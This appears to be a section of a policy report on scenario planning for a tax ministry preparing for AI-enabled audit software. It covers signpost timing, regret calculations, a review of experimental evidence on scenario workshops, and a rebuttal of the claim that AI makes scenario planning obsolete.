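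Signposts also go out of date. In Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators, the best AI systems score well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Another chapter of the same review reports that one system had scored about 85% by 20 February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The ministry should date every reading and choose a harder measure before AI systems reach the top score on the current one.

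### When the signal comes too late

Critics of staged plans object that when progress is fast, the signal comes too late for action to be useful. The ministry can check this by adding up its delays. If figures reach it after three months, it takes six months to decide, and it needs two years to buy the software and train people, the total delay is 33 months.

The ministry's earlier extrapolation put capable audit software at mid-2029 on the fast trend and mid-2033 on the slow one. On the slow trend, the ministry would therefore need its signal by about October 2030. On the fast trend, it would have needed the signal by September 2026, which has already passed. The objection is therefore correct for this plan if progress follows the fast trend. A better signpost would not help, and staged preparation would amount to paying for monitoring while waiting.

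The ministry might still cut its delays from 33 months to 15 by negotiating contracts, drafting regulations and agreeing on a default decision in advance. Even on the fast trend, a signal in March 2028 would then be early enough. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about policy for displaced workers. Governments can wait for visible job losses before paying out more, but they have to build retraining capacity and benefits that workers can carry between jobs beforehand, because these take years of legislative and administrative work. For the shortest credible timelines, Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing actions that governments can carry out quickly.

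An imperfect trigger can still be worth having. Suppose the original staged plan's trigger comes in time in 80% of take-offs. The plan then averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, which is 2.8 below the best option and still a smaller regret than heavy preparation's 5. On this way of counting, staged preparation keeps its lead unless the trigger fails in more than three take-offs out of four. A planner who cares about the worst case will instead treat "take-off with a late trigger" as a fourth scenario, which seems the better choice when the failure would be permanent. For the tax ministry, the average is defensible because a backlog of appeals is expensive but recoverable.

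### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Frith and Tapinos (2020) write in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely provides robust evidence. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) point out in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that researchers have counted 23 distinct ways of building scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness.

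The earliest experiments tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students give ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests less confidence. He had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), by contrast, used a control group and found that psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident than the controls in their forecasts of things like the world's population.

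Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied professionals rather than students in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where invited experts judged real investments in roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered the same questions before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after hearing about all of them. Between the first and last round, experts changed 55% of their judgements at a state transport department and 69% at an ocean port. Yet average confidence at the port barely changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814.

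Derbyshire and colleagues report that they also failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because someone can become less sure what a profit margin will be in ten years and remain just as sure that a port needs a new rail link. But they give the ministry little reason to expect a scenario workshop to reduce managers' overconfidence.

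Working with a single scenario pushed the experts' judgements towards investments that were useful in it and away from those that were wasteful. When port experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes favoured it, compared with 47% of changes across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed about a third of their judgements, roughly half the average rate. If the ministry's managers read only "Empty desks", they will probably want fewer trainees, whatever the merits of the plan.

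The most useful result for planners came from a workshop at a federal transport agency, where 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from specific project commitments to a flexible fund. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. A shift like this would lead a ministry from heavy to staged preparation.

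The evidence for it is weaker than the reported odds of less than one in a thousand suggest. Phadnis and colleagues treated the 351 answers as independent, but each expert supplied 13 of them. There was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some answers might have changed after any full day's discussion of freight. The experts could also see on the questionnaire how flexible each option was. More flexibility is an improvement only if it is worth its price, and no one can know after one day whether that is true of a 30-year investment.

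*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) provides the best evidence that scenario planning improves decision-making. Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains instead of losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Random assignment makes the study's design stronger than Schoemaker's. However, the students rated their own decisions, and Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that the students resembled real strategists or that the exercise resembled real strategy work.

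Evidence about whole organisations is thinner. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues note that successful companies may be more likely to have the time and money for scenario planning. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, a quasi-experiment, found no significant change in how agile participants thought their organisation was.

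*Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (2023), by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette in the journal *Futures*, reviews earlier reviews. Such a review can compare the aims of different types of scenario planning, but its evidence of effectiveness depends on the tests that the earlier reviews found. Phadnis and colleagues had already observed that two widely cited surveys of the field, from 2005 and 2010, mention no empirical assessments.

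A ministry with 20,000 staff could produce better evidence than most of this literature provides. It could randomly assign half its managers to plan recruitment with the four scenarios and the other half to spend the same time discussing a single forecast, then compare their plans. If each manager makes one choice, about 170 in each group would be enough to detect a shift as large as the one from 65% to 50%. Managers in the two groups would talk to each other, which is one reason Derbyshire and colleagues consider such experiments hard to run inside an organisation. Assigning whole regional offices to one group or the other would reduce this problem but require more managers.

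A European Environment Agency technical report that reviewed 52 studies found that even well-crafted scenarios fail to have their intended effect if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people who matter or have no firm place in the organisation. This is a reason for the tax ministry to put the regret table in the annual budget papers, where somebody has to sign it.

### Does AI move too fast for scenarios?

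Stefan Michel, a management professor at IMD in Switzerland, thinks AI has made scenario planning obsolete. His IMD article *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) argues that the method suits a single unknown, such as the oil price, but not AI, which interacts with many other technologies. He lists 24 of them, from robotics to quantum computing, and cites ChatGPT's count of 16,777,239 combinations to track. He recommends that companies learn by using AI instead of trying to guess where it will lead.

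The count is slightly wrong, since 24 technologies form 16,777,191 groups of two or more, but the error doesn't affect Michel's argument. The argument is weak because a large number of combinations doesn't rule out scenarios. Planners have never tried to follow every combination. Shell's planners had to consider the aims of several governments as well as the oil price, and the Centre for Future Generations reduced 512 combinations to five groups of scenarios. A ministry needs to distinguish only futures that call for different decisions, and blockchain, which is on Michel's list, may not change the number of inspectors in any of them. Michel also asks that scenarios be likely, but that is a test for forecasts.

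The objection about speed is stronger. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider it infeasible to hold a new workshop every time conditions change, so they propose rerunning their program on new data instead. That would help when starting conditions change, such as hostilities between countries, but less when AI makes something possible that the analyst's rules do not cover, since someone would first have to notice and write a new rule. The Government Office for Science tries to make its scenarios last longer by describing outcomes in 2030, such as the tasks people still do better than AI, instead of tracking individual models.

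Parts of a plan also go out of date at different rates. The ministry can check its signposts every quarter and rescore its options every year, and each task takes days. It needs new scenarios only when events no longer fit any of the old ones, or when the remaining differences between them would not change any decision.

Michel's alternative is good advice for decisions that a company can reverse. The ministry's trial on 300 closed cases takes this approach, and the planners will probably learn more about audits from it than from another workshop. But the results will arrive in late 2027, after that year's 400 trainees have started work. The ministry therefore has to decide without those results whether to admit the trainees, even though some of them will still work there in 2060.
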